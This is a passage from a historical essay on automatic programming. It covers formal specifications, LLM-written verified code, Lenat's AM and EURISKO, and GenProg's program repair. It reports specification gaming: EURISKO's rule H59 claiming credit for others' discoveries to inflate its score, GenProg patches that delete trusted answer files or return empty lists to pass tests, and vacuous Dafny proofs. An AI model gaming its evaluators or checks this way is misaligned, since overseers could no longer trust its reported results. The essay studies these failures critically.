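Someone has to define "ordered" and "permutation" for the machine. A list is ordered if it has fewer than two items, or if its first item is no greater than its second and the list without its first item is ordered. An empty list is a permutation only of itself. Any other list is a permutation of a list $z$ if $z$ contains its first item and its remaining items are a permutation of $z$ with one copy of that item removed.

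A sorting program can be equally short. It returns an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sorts everything after the first item, then inserts that item into the sorted result, before the first element that is not smaller, or at the end if there is none. Someone who can write the definitions without a mistake could probably have written the program.

By the 1980s this had become a common criticism from within the field. Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California had designed a formal specification language called Gist. People found its specifications so hard to read that the group built a tool to paraphrase them in English. In his 1985 review of fifteen years of automatic programming, Balzer treats getting the specification right as a large part of the work. In 1988 Charles Rich and Richard Waters of MIT listed the idea that requirements can be complete among the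 myths about automatic programming. Looking back over the whole period, Arnania and colleagues conclude that formal specifications are often at least as hard to write as the code.

The comparison with sorting is somewhat unfair, though. Once someone has defined "permutation", others can use it in hundreds of specifications. A specification also stays the same when a faster program replaces a slow one. For some problems, it is far easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

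### The narrow domains where it worked

Defenders of the approach replied that it works when the system contains a lot of knowledge about one subject. DEDALUS already relied on such knowledge, with many rules about numbers, lists and sets. Douglas Smith's CYPRESS system used a logic related to Manna and Waldinger's and ran on a computer.

Smith built his next system, KIDS, at the Kestrel Institute in California. According to Arnania and colleagues, it produced programs for real transport scheduling problems. The user wrote a declarative description of the problem and then chose a general strategy, such as dividing the problem into smaller ones and combining their solutions. The system carried out each step while keeping the program correct.

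This partly answers both complaints. In a narrow domain, experts can define the vocabulary once, so that each new specification is short, and the choice of strategy reduces the search. But a person now supplies the domain knowledge and much of the direction. Campaigne worried about experimenters who in effect write the program themselves, and that worry applies here too, but the knowledge in KIDS was reusable. A theory of scheduling can serve for many schedules, while Campaigne's restrictions suited one small task. Broader use of the method remained rare, and for complex software the user ended up guiding the proof by hand.

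### Language models that write the proof

Language models can now propose a program and its proof together, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the proof. The model does not need to reason reliably, because the checker will catch a false step.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems built on classical algorithms, divides the task into writing a program, a specification and a proof that connects them. It uses Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose checker does most of the proving automatically, with hints from the author, and Verus does something similar for Rust programs. In Lean, the author builds the proof step by step. *AlgoVeri* contrasts a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus with a "search barrier" in Lean. The search barrier is the obstacle that Manna and Waldinger set aside.

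The largest test of this kind that had appeared by September 2025 is by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs:

| System | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The problems differ between the three systems, so the rates don't directly show which one is easiest. In Dafny, success on the narrower task of verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. All of these rates are extraordinary by the standards of the 1970s, and they suggest that weak search was a large part of why the early systems stalled.

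However, the models received a ready-made specification. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. This is encouraging for the search, but the difficulty that Balzer, Rich and Waters described comes earlier, when a person turns a wish into a formal statement.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what its author wanted, because the author's wish is not a formal statement. This limit would matter even more in a system like the Gödel machine, a later design that can rewrite any part of itself once it has a suitable proof.

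In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another group's method, in which a language model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 small programming tasks. The Dafny checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the results, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the output should be. For those programs, the checker had confirmed only that they were well formed and would terminate, so a program could be verified and still produce the wrong output.

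Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs referred to a condition defined in a separate specification. That figure slightly exaggerates the problem, since a few of the others stated a condition, possibly a sensible one, directly in the code. Still, about 93 per cent of all attempts passed the basic tests. The original method never asked the model for a general statement of the program's purpose, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the method.

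Their own system rejects any component that does not refer to a separate specification. On one set of Rust tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced fully verified programs, but 124 of those (11.5 per cent) still failed hidden tests. On a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests. Another likely cause is a specification that is too weak.

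They illustrate that cause with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification has a condition named "MaxCorrect", which requires only that the output not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this condition, so the proof is valid even though the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. This is the same mistake as the empty list in the sorting example, but the condition's name makes it harder to notice.

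Testing the specification itself can catch such errors. One method, Post2Exe, turns the output condition into a small program and checks whether it accepts known right answers and rejects known wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe and three other checks to 1,316 programs from the second set that had a proof and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 passed all four checks. Someone who knows what the program is for must again supply the right and wrong answers, and Post2Exe will miss any mistake that none of these examples exposes.

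## EURISKO, 1976–1983: a program that rated and rewrote its own rules

Friedberg's machine and the theorem provers got their goals from a person, either as a mark after each run or as a written specification. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two programs without such goals, AM and its successor EURISKO. Both rated their own ideas and kept working on the ones that rated well. EURISKO also rated and rewrote the rules it worked by, and one of the first rules it wrote got almost the highest possible score without discovering anything.

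Lenat came to this work from automatic programming. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes his early system Beings, a set of about a hundred small routines with names like Psychologist and Loop Expert. By sending each other requests, they reproduced a program from Patrick Winston's doctorate that learned to recognise simple arrangements of blocks. They could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each routine only the facts it needed for that one job. He told Johnson that knowing where you want to go "makes it too easy to get there", and he decided to write a program whose end result wasn't specified in advance.

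### How AM reached arithmetic

Lenat earned his doctorate in 1976 with AM, short for Automated Mathematician. The program started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight". One of AM's heuristics was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to generalize any concept that had few examples. Others were for judging how useful or interesting a result was, and these judgements took the place of a goal.

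According to Johnson, AM got from the union of sets to addition, and from there to multiplication and exponentiation. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then produced versions of famous statements, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

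The steps behind this were simple edits to code. AM's language was LISP, whose programs are lists that other LISP programs can take apart and change. Each concept had a short piece of LISP that tested whether something was an example of it. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains the method with the concept "set of sets". In words, the test and one possible edit of it are:

- Original: *s* is a set, and every member of *s* is a set.
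- Edited: *s* is a list, and every member of *s* is a list.

AM replaced "set" with "list". It treated the new code as the definition of a similar but more general concept, created an entry for it, and perhaps later searched for examples. The result makes sense in this case, but the edit did not guarantee that it would.

Lenat concluded that AM had been searching through small LISP programs, not mathematical ideas. LISP grew out of work on the foundations of mathematics, so common mathematical functions have short definitions in it, and a small change to one of these definitions often gives another useful one. He wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

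After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Meanwhile, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

### Why the same edits ruined heuristics

At first Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, since he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. He added new ones, and the share of good concepts rose slightly. He then decided that the program should find its own heuristics. This seemed easy, because a heuristic was a piece of LISP like any other concept, so AM's rules could edit each other. But when he tried it, "the results were terrible", time after time.

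He decided the reason was the length of the heuristics. Each had an IF part that described when to use it and a THEN part that described what to do, and many of these parts ran to more than a page of LISP. The lines of a long rule depend on each other, so changing one usually breaks something elsewhere.

Lenat solved this by dividing the rules into smaller pieces. For example, many heuristics printed a message near the end of their run. He created a slot, a labelled space in the rule's description, called ThenFinallyPrint, and moved the printing instructions there. He did the same for other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN part was left. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations again produced a high proportion of good results.

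A slot's label also limits what code the slot can sensibly hold. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts creates new entries, usually by copying and modifying an old one, and should take about ten seconds per entry. With this information, an editing rule can make meaningful changes to the code.

Lenat's slots were roughly the "suitable units" that Campaigne had thought scoring would need, but developing them took Lenat about six years. EURISKO eventually proposed new kinds of slot itself, but people had designed most of the vocabulary that made its edits succeed.

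### Units, Worth and agendas

EURISKO stored everything it worked on as a unit, a named entry with slots. For a war game called Traveller, Lenat described a weapon in a unit called EnergyGun. Lenat printed the whole unit, and these are some of its slots:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical object in the game | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
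| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful this unit has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or rule that made the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981 | When that happened |

Both kinds of worth run from 0 to 1000. EURISKO lowered the Worth of energy guns because, in dozens of simulated battles, ships with enough armour were immune to them. It lowered their MyWorth because it had spent time comparing them with other weapons and gained little from it.

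The fall in Worth also led EURISKO to a new rule, that a weapon which can't hit anything at one of the ranges probably isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the program had reached it from the wrong cause, because the main trouble with energy guns was the armour, not their range.

EURISKO organised its work in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then a rule that might help with the task. Each task had a rating with reasons attached. These reasons tended to become outdated, so ratings nearly always fell over time. EURISKO therefore only had to recalculate the rating of the top task. If another task now ranked higher, the program moved the old one down and recalculated the rating of the new top task. After each task it recorded the time, the memory used and the results.

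Lenat (1981) saved a log of a run on 24 March 1981, which starts with 57 kinds of slot and the concept of perfect squares. The program had no examples of perfect squares, so it created a task to find some and rated the task 825, or "AlmostCertain" to be worthwhile.

### Rules that edited rules

Rules were units too, with slots, a creator and a worth, so one rule could work on another. Lenat gives the example of a rule called H12. It had been used often, and a second rule recommended trying to generalise anything often used with success. H12 began with a quick check of several conditions joined by AND, and a third rule replaced the AND with OR.

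The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it was relevant no more often than H12 and saved no noticeable time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, and another banned generalising the quick check at all. EURISKO treated most of these bans as probably too extreme, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent.

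This was more informative than Friedberg's right-or-wrong mark, because the program could identify which edit had produced the failure and form a rule about a whole class of edits.

EURISKO's edits to ordinary LISP code went less well. LISP has a fast test, EQ, for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether two objects have the same content. One of EURISKO's heuristics recommended replacing a function with another that used fewer resources and could "often" do the same job, even if not always. EURISKO therefore started replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were bugs, because EQ returns false for two separate copies of the same list.

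EURISKO also learned to overwrite data belonging to LISP's basic symbols, which damaged the system it was running on, and Lenat found this hard to prevent. He had hoped the program would improve its main control loop, and had stored the loop as units for that purpose, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought the program would be better suited to subjects with less history behind them.

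### The Traveller contests

One such subject was Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest in which Traveller players each design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits and send it into battle. A ship has about 50 features with roughly ten settings each, which gives about $10^{50}$ possible designs, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Lenat entered the national tournaments of July 1981 and July 1982. He had never played the game before the first one.

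He described the rules to EURISKO in 146 units, which he added by hand, and gave it a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with a huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that about twenty very large ships was the best choice.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and looked for the differences that could explain the result. It wrote several possible rules, any of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, and had them fight. The resulting rules guided the next changes. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament.

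The winning fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Lenat describes the usual course of its battles:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships left | EURISKO's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not stated |

EURISKO lost more ships than its opponent in every exchange listed, but it could afford to.

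The fleet also included a small, very agile ship with no armour that practically nothing could hit. EURISKO had identified its value when a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulated battle that its side had otherwise lost. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly he could leave only this ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

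For the 1982 contest, the organisers banned repairs during battle, among other changes. EURISKO still had a general rule from the first contest, that the best choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. It used this rule to design a fleet that was mostly very fast and had no armour, and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him to stay away and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. In his own paper, revised in October 1982, Lenat was still looking forward to the next contest, so they probably asked him after that.

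### How much of the victory was EURISKO's

By the time of that paper, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program and wrote that neither could have won alone.

The simulated battles were only part of the evaluator, because they determined which fleet won, while Lenat decided which explanations of the win would influence later designs. He says that some of the faulty rules he caught would have wasted enormous amounts of time before EURISKO corrected them.

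It is hard to know how much the heuristics contributed, because Lenat reports no comparison run for Traveller without them or without his own pruning. He thought random or systematic search was unlikely to succeed with so many possible designs. Minsky had wanted Friedberg to show at least one result better than chance, and the same request would be reasonable here. Lenat did make the comparison in a simulation of biological evolution, where random mutation made almost no progress and mutation guided by heuristics progressed quickly. This supports his view, although fleets may behave differently from simulated animals.

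The second-placed fleet in 1981 was similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme. At least one other entrant had therefore come close to the same idea, so other players could have found such designs too.

### Whose loophole it was

Many of EURISKO's best designs relied on quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which had no effect on the ship's ability to fight.

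Nobody would build a real warship for this reason, and Lenat calls such findings "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. He did not regard them as a failure, because they helped him win the tournament, and he was not trying to learn about naval warfare.

The organisers had written the rules to model battles between plausible fleets. They saw an unhittable lifeboat that could force endless restarts as a loophole, and they closed it the next year. Whether the program's behaviour counted as a success depended on whether the observer cared about the score itself or about what the score was meant to represent.

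Lenat thought EURISKO had an advantage here because it lacked common sense. Most players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare. EURISKO had few assumptions about what a fleet should look like, so it could search parts of the rules that those players had ignored.

### H59

Inside EURISKO, Lenat was in the organisers' position. He had set up the scores himself, and they were supposed to stand for usefulness.

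One of the first rules EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they looked at the rule they could not see what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Johnson tells what seems to be the same story without giving the rule's number. In his version, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots.

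The trick worked because EURISKO judged a rule partly by what it had produced. Suppose a rule that searches for primes makes a conjecture with a Worth of 800. The conjecture's record names that rule as its source, so the rule earns a higher score. Once H59 has added its name to the record, it gets credit too. H59 can add its name to every good conjecture in the system, so it can collect more credit than any rule credited only for its own conjectures, and it gains more as the other rules improve.

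Friedberg's scoring had a milder version of this problem, since a useless instruction could gain credit by luck. H59, however, could gain credit by writing to the record that determined it.

The rule need not have wanted a high score, because EURISKO produced many variants of its rules and kept the ones that rated well. A rule that raised its own rating was certain to do well under that procedure, as was a rule that found good conjectures.

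Lenat found the problem with H59 by reading the rule and watching what it did. He could not have found it from the scores alone, because H59 scored highest.

### The rule that called for its own deletion

During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO wrote another rule, that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule also applied to itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which stopped the deletions.

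This was luck. If EURISKO had deleted the rules in random order, it would have removed, on average, half of the others before reaching this one. In the worst case, it would have lost everything it had learned about its own methods.

The rule overgeneralised from the fact that many machine-written rules were bad. A similar generalisation produced the useful ban on replacing AND with OR. EURISKO normally tested such sweeping rules before relying on them, but testing gave little protection against a rule that could erase the rest of the system the first time it was used.

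### The protected layer

Lenat found tricks like H59's particularly difficult to prevent because EURISKO's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. If he had added a rule to remove false names from the list of discoverers, other rules could have rewritten it, lowered its rating or deleted it.

Even if no rule targeted the safeguard, EURISKO might eventually weaken it by accident, because the program was constantly generalising and specialising its rules. A rule like H59 would then score highly again, and EURISKO would keep both the rule and the edit that had weakened the safeguard. Adding a second safeguard to protect the first would not solve the problem, because EURISKO could edit that one too.

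In the end Lenat settled on "a small 'meta-level' of protected code" that the rest of the program could not change, an early example of a protected evaluator. His paper doesn't describe what this layer contained. To stop H59, it would have had to control at least what could be listed as a discoverer or how that list affected a rule's score.

The protected layer was a retreat from the idea behind EURISKO. Lenat had wanted rules, rules about rules and even the control loop to be units that the program could improve, and he had argued that rules and rules about rules need not be separated. The protected code introduced a different separation, between what the program could change and what it could not. Thórisson and colleagues later expected every self-programming system to have some such fixed part, and the much later Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed outer loop.

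Protection also solves only part of the problem. It stops a rule from altering its score or the record behind it, but the rule can still earn a high score from a bad measure, as the 99-person ships did in Traveller. Protecting the scores would not have prevented the mass deletion either, which used an ability EURISKO needed for removing bad rules. The layer would have had to restrict deletion as well.

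Lenat was another evaluator that EURISKO's rules could not edit. He looked at the results only about twice per day of machine time, but he could consider whether a rule made sense, which the scores did not measure.

### The dispute over AM

While Lenat was working on EURISKO, other researchers were trying to establish what AM had achieved. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a general complaint about artificial intelligence research. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained, which gave others no stable base for further work. They called AM's performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure".

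If readers can't tell exactly how AM worked, they can't tell how much of its claimed discovery of arithmetic Lenat had built in. He conceded part of this point in his 1983 paper. AM had started with the multiset, a collection that can contain repeats. Lenat called multisets the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions, and wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic therefore had little significance.

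The journal printed *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, directly after the criticism. Lenat and Brown attribute a crucial role to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts, and ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program discovers. This gives AM a theory, as the critics had demanded, but it also moves some of the credit from the program to the people who designed LISP and chose the slots.

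Ken Haase of MIT praised Lenat for continuing to study AM's problems. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalls that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach by very simple methods, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. He says researchers usually abandoned a program after a few examples and brief fame, whereas Lenat tried to explain what had gone wrong.

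Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University wrote on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, that AM was a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

Dietterich seems right that the experiments were missing. Lenat first explained AM's decline by its lack of suitable heuristics and later by the growing length of its definitions. Both may have contributed. AM improved only slightly after he added new heuristics, which fits the later explanation somewhat better, but a proper test would have varied one factor at a time. Lenat admitted that his account was circular, because he used his criteria for a suitable subject to explain the same runs he had derived them from.

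### The recovered source code

For about forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check much of this. He kept EURISKO's code to himself, and when asked in later decades, he said he had no copy of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found the files in SAILDART, an online archive of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive. They include AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller.

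The code is dense and often uncommented, but it looked as if it might be complete. Another user then got EURISKO to run in Medley, a modern version of the LISP system it was written for, "with almost no changes". So the program existed in working form, and researchers can now examine how it assigned Worth and edited its rules, which Lenat's papers mostly describe in prose. The finder has also published AM's files. *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, by white-flame, presents them with the thesis's description of the computer AM ran on.

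White_Flame got EURISKO to run but has not reported repeating its results, such as producing a new Traveller fleet or another rule like H59. Lenat's part in the contests would be hard to reproduce, because the fleets depended on his decisions about which rules to keep. The surviving version also may not be the one that won, since its files come from Stanford and Lenat ran the Traveller simulations on Xerox machines.

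## Genetic programming and automatic bug repair: test cases as the goal

EURISKO kept its own scores, and its rule H59 could write to the records behind them. In genetic programming, the score comes from outside the system. A person supplies some inputs and the correct output for each, and the system breeds programs whose outputs get closer to the correct ones. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) names a 1985 paper by Cramer as the first on the method. John Koza of Stanford University made it widely known with his book *Genetic Programming* (1992).

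Koza wanted to know how to get a computer to do what needs to be done without telling it how, according to MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents*. Friedberg had described his own goal in almost the same words.

### One generation of a small formula

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. In the tree for x + (x × x), the plus sign is at the top and has two branches. One leads to x, and the other leads to the multiplication sign, which has an x on each of its own branches.

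Every branch is a complete small program, so the system can cut it off and attach it to another tree, and the result still runs. Minsky and Campaigne had complained that Friedberg's method scored single instructions, which do nothing alone. A branch is closer to the kind of unit they had in mind.

Suppose someone wants the formula x² + x and gives the system only four examples: 0 should give 0, 1 should give 2, 2 should give 6 and 3 should give 12. The system starts with four random programs and, for each one, adds up how far its outputs are from the correct answers. This total error is the program's fitness, the number the system uses to select programs, and lower is better.

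| Program | Outputs for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| x + 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 16 |

Selection is partly random, but it favours the programs near the top. Say it picks the first three as parents.

Crossover exchanges branches between two parents. If the system swaps the whole of x × x with the second x in x + x, the children are x + (x × x), with an error of 0, and x alone, with an error of 14. Each parent has three places to cut, so there are nine possible swaps. Two of them give the right formula, and four others only exchange one x for another.

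Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. If it replaces the 2 in x + 2 with 2 × x, the child is x + (2 × x). Its outputs are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and its error is 4, lower than any parent's. If the crossover had failed, this child would have had the lowest error in the next generation, and changing its 2 to an x would have produced a correct program.

Friedberg's Teacher would only have marked all four starting programs wrong. The total error distinguishes between them, and in this case it also leads towards the answer.

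The four examples still fit more than one formula. The expression x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also has an error of 0, but for an input of 4 it gives 44 instead of 20. This is unlikely to cause a problem here because the search will almost certainly find the short formula first.

Adding up all the errors also throws information away. A popular alternative, lexicase selection, puts the examples in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first one. It then compares the remaining programs on the second example, and so on until one program is left or the examples run out. This way, a program that is excellent on a few hard examples but poor on the others can become a parent.

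### Reinvented patents and beginners' exercises

Koza worked on a much larger scale, with about half a million random programs in the first generation and a cluster of 1,000 computers. He applied the method to analogue circuits and controllers, among other things, and measured success by whether the results duplicated or infringed existing patents. The first matches were with patents filed between 1917 and 1974. By the early 2000s, two results had matched patents filed in 2000 or later.

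Patents were a convenient benchmark because someone had already judged each of those inventions worth protecting. MIT Technology Review asked Koza when the method would invent something new. He laughed and replied, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." Only an expert in the field could recognise a good new invention, and the method had produced designs faster than an expert could review them, leaving tens of thousands of surviving designs to look through.

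Critics often say that genetic programming optimised small programs and never wrote large ones, and the benchmark results mostly support them. Sobania and colleagues reviewed 54 papers that used a standard set of 29 exercises meant for novice programmers, such as finding the smallest of four whole numbers. Between them, evolutionary methods had solved all but three of the exercises, but results tended to be worse on problems that had several subproblems or needed a loop. Sobania and colleagues recommend scoring the steps towards a solution as well as the final output, which is similar to what Newell had proposed for chess in the 1950s.

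### GenProg starts from a program that nearly works

One way around the size limit is to start with a large program that people have already written. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presented a system, later known as GenProg, that evolves corrections to faulty software without a formal specification. Its goal is to pass a suite of tests. The tests that the program already passes represent everything it should keep doing, and at least one failing test represents the bug.

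Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe an improved version. It treats each candidate as a patch, a list of edits to the original program, and works roughly like this:

1. GenProg records which statements each test reaches. A statement that only failing tests reach is ten times as likely to be edited as one that passing tests reach too.
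2. It makes random edits. Each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement from the same program, or replaces one statement with such a copy.
3. It runs each patched program on the failing tests and a random tenth of the others. Passing a test that used to fail counts double.
4. It selects the better patches, mixes their edits and mutates the results.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test, or after ten generations of 40 patches.

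GenProg never writes a new statement. Its designers assumed that a large program probably contains the code needed for its own repair somewhere else.

The 2012 trial covered 105 defects in eight widely used programs, including the interpreters for the PHP and Python languages. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. Le Goues and colleagues reported repairing 55 of the defects. The trial cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* records that the work won a bronze award for human-competitive results.

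The paper compares two repairs closely with human programmers' corrections. One fixed a bug in how Python handled the year "70". The human had removed 17 lines of special processing and a table that those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the table in memory, empty and harmless. The paper adds that nobody had inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand, and that developers would have to check any patch before using it.

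### An empty list and a deleted answer file

In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's designers, illustrated what went wrong by comparing automatic repair to a child who gets into the bathtub as told and then points out that nobody mentioned washing.

One of his examples came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list. This is the same loophole as in the incomplete sorting specification, but in a running system. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, also recounts the incident.

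In another case, a web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. None of the five tests used that function, so GenProg removed the function. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair.

Other patches interfered with the tests themselves. One set of tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted answers. GenProg's patch made the program delete the trusted file and produce no output, and the comparison passed. Lenat had put some of EURISKO's code out of reach of its rules to prevent much the same problem, and the trusted answers needed the same protection.

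Weimer proposed that anyone who writes tests for such a system check whether they would pass an empty program, one that runs forever, or one that always crashes. He said the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite.

### The re-examination of 2015

Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT examined GenProg's published patches one at a time in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They first checked whether each patched program gave the right output on the inputs in its own test suite, and called the patch "plausible" if it did. They then checked whether the plausible patches fixed the defect. They also examined two related systems, RSRepair, which replaces the evolutionary search with a random one, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

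| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Right on all their own test inputs | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

By this count, GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 55 defects it claimed to have repaired. The Python date bug is almost certainly one of the 2, since it was the only Python defect among the 55. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches even gave the right output on the test inputs.

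Faulty test scripts had let those patches through. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 means success. For libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only this code, not the image. GenProg's testing code for PHP read only part of the number that the operating system returned, so some crashes looked like successes. Weimer had described this mix-up in 2013.

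The PHP experiment had a second fault, this one in its setup. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore pass by making the test script malfunction. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

Most of the plausible patches removed functionality. Typically, only one test covered a feature, and that test exposed a bug in it, so a patch that disabled the feature passed. One patch left gzip, a compression tool, unable to decompress any non-empty file. Some libtiff patches removed a faulty safety check and reopened a hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

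Le Goues and colleagues had collected the 105 defects by looking for tests that an old version of a program failed and a newer one passed. Qi and colleagues found that in 36 of these cases the developers had deliberately changed what the program does rather than corrected a mistake. In those cases, GenProg was supposed to "repair" software that had done what its developers wanted at the time.

Other researchers got a somewhat better result in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) rebuilt GenProg in that language and tested it alongside two other systems on 224 bugs. Of 42 sampled patches, 8 were undoubtedly correct. Only one person judged each patch, but even a generous allowance for error would leave most of the sample in doubt.

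### Better tests, and then no patches at all

Weak tests were not the whole problem, because GenProg still failed to find correct patches when the tests were better. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. When they added tests that exposed those patches too and reran it, GenProg produced no patches.

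So GenProg's patch generator was weak as well. The search space of SPR, a later system that can make more kinds of edit, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

The fitness score was little help either. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a patch could score higher than the unrepaired program only by passing every test. This is Minsky's flat-topped hill again, where an evolutionary search is hardly better than a random one. RSRepair, which guesses at random, was reported to need fewer attempts than GenProg.

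*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives a more positive account of GenProg's cases, reporting that better tests or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to a properly debugged program. That probably holds for examples like the web server, where GenProg could find a good patch. The 2015 reruns show that it doesn't hold when there is no good patch to find.

The MIT group also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. Kali found correct patches for 3 defects and plausible ones for 27, while GenProg had found 2 and 18. The comparison is a little unfair to GenProg, which stopped as soon as a patch passed the faulty scripts, but years of work on evolutionary search had still not produced better results than simply removing functionality.

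### What GenProg's designers replied

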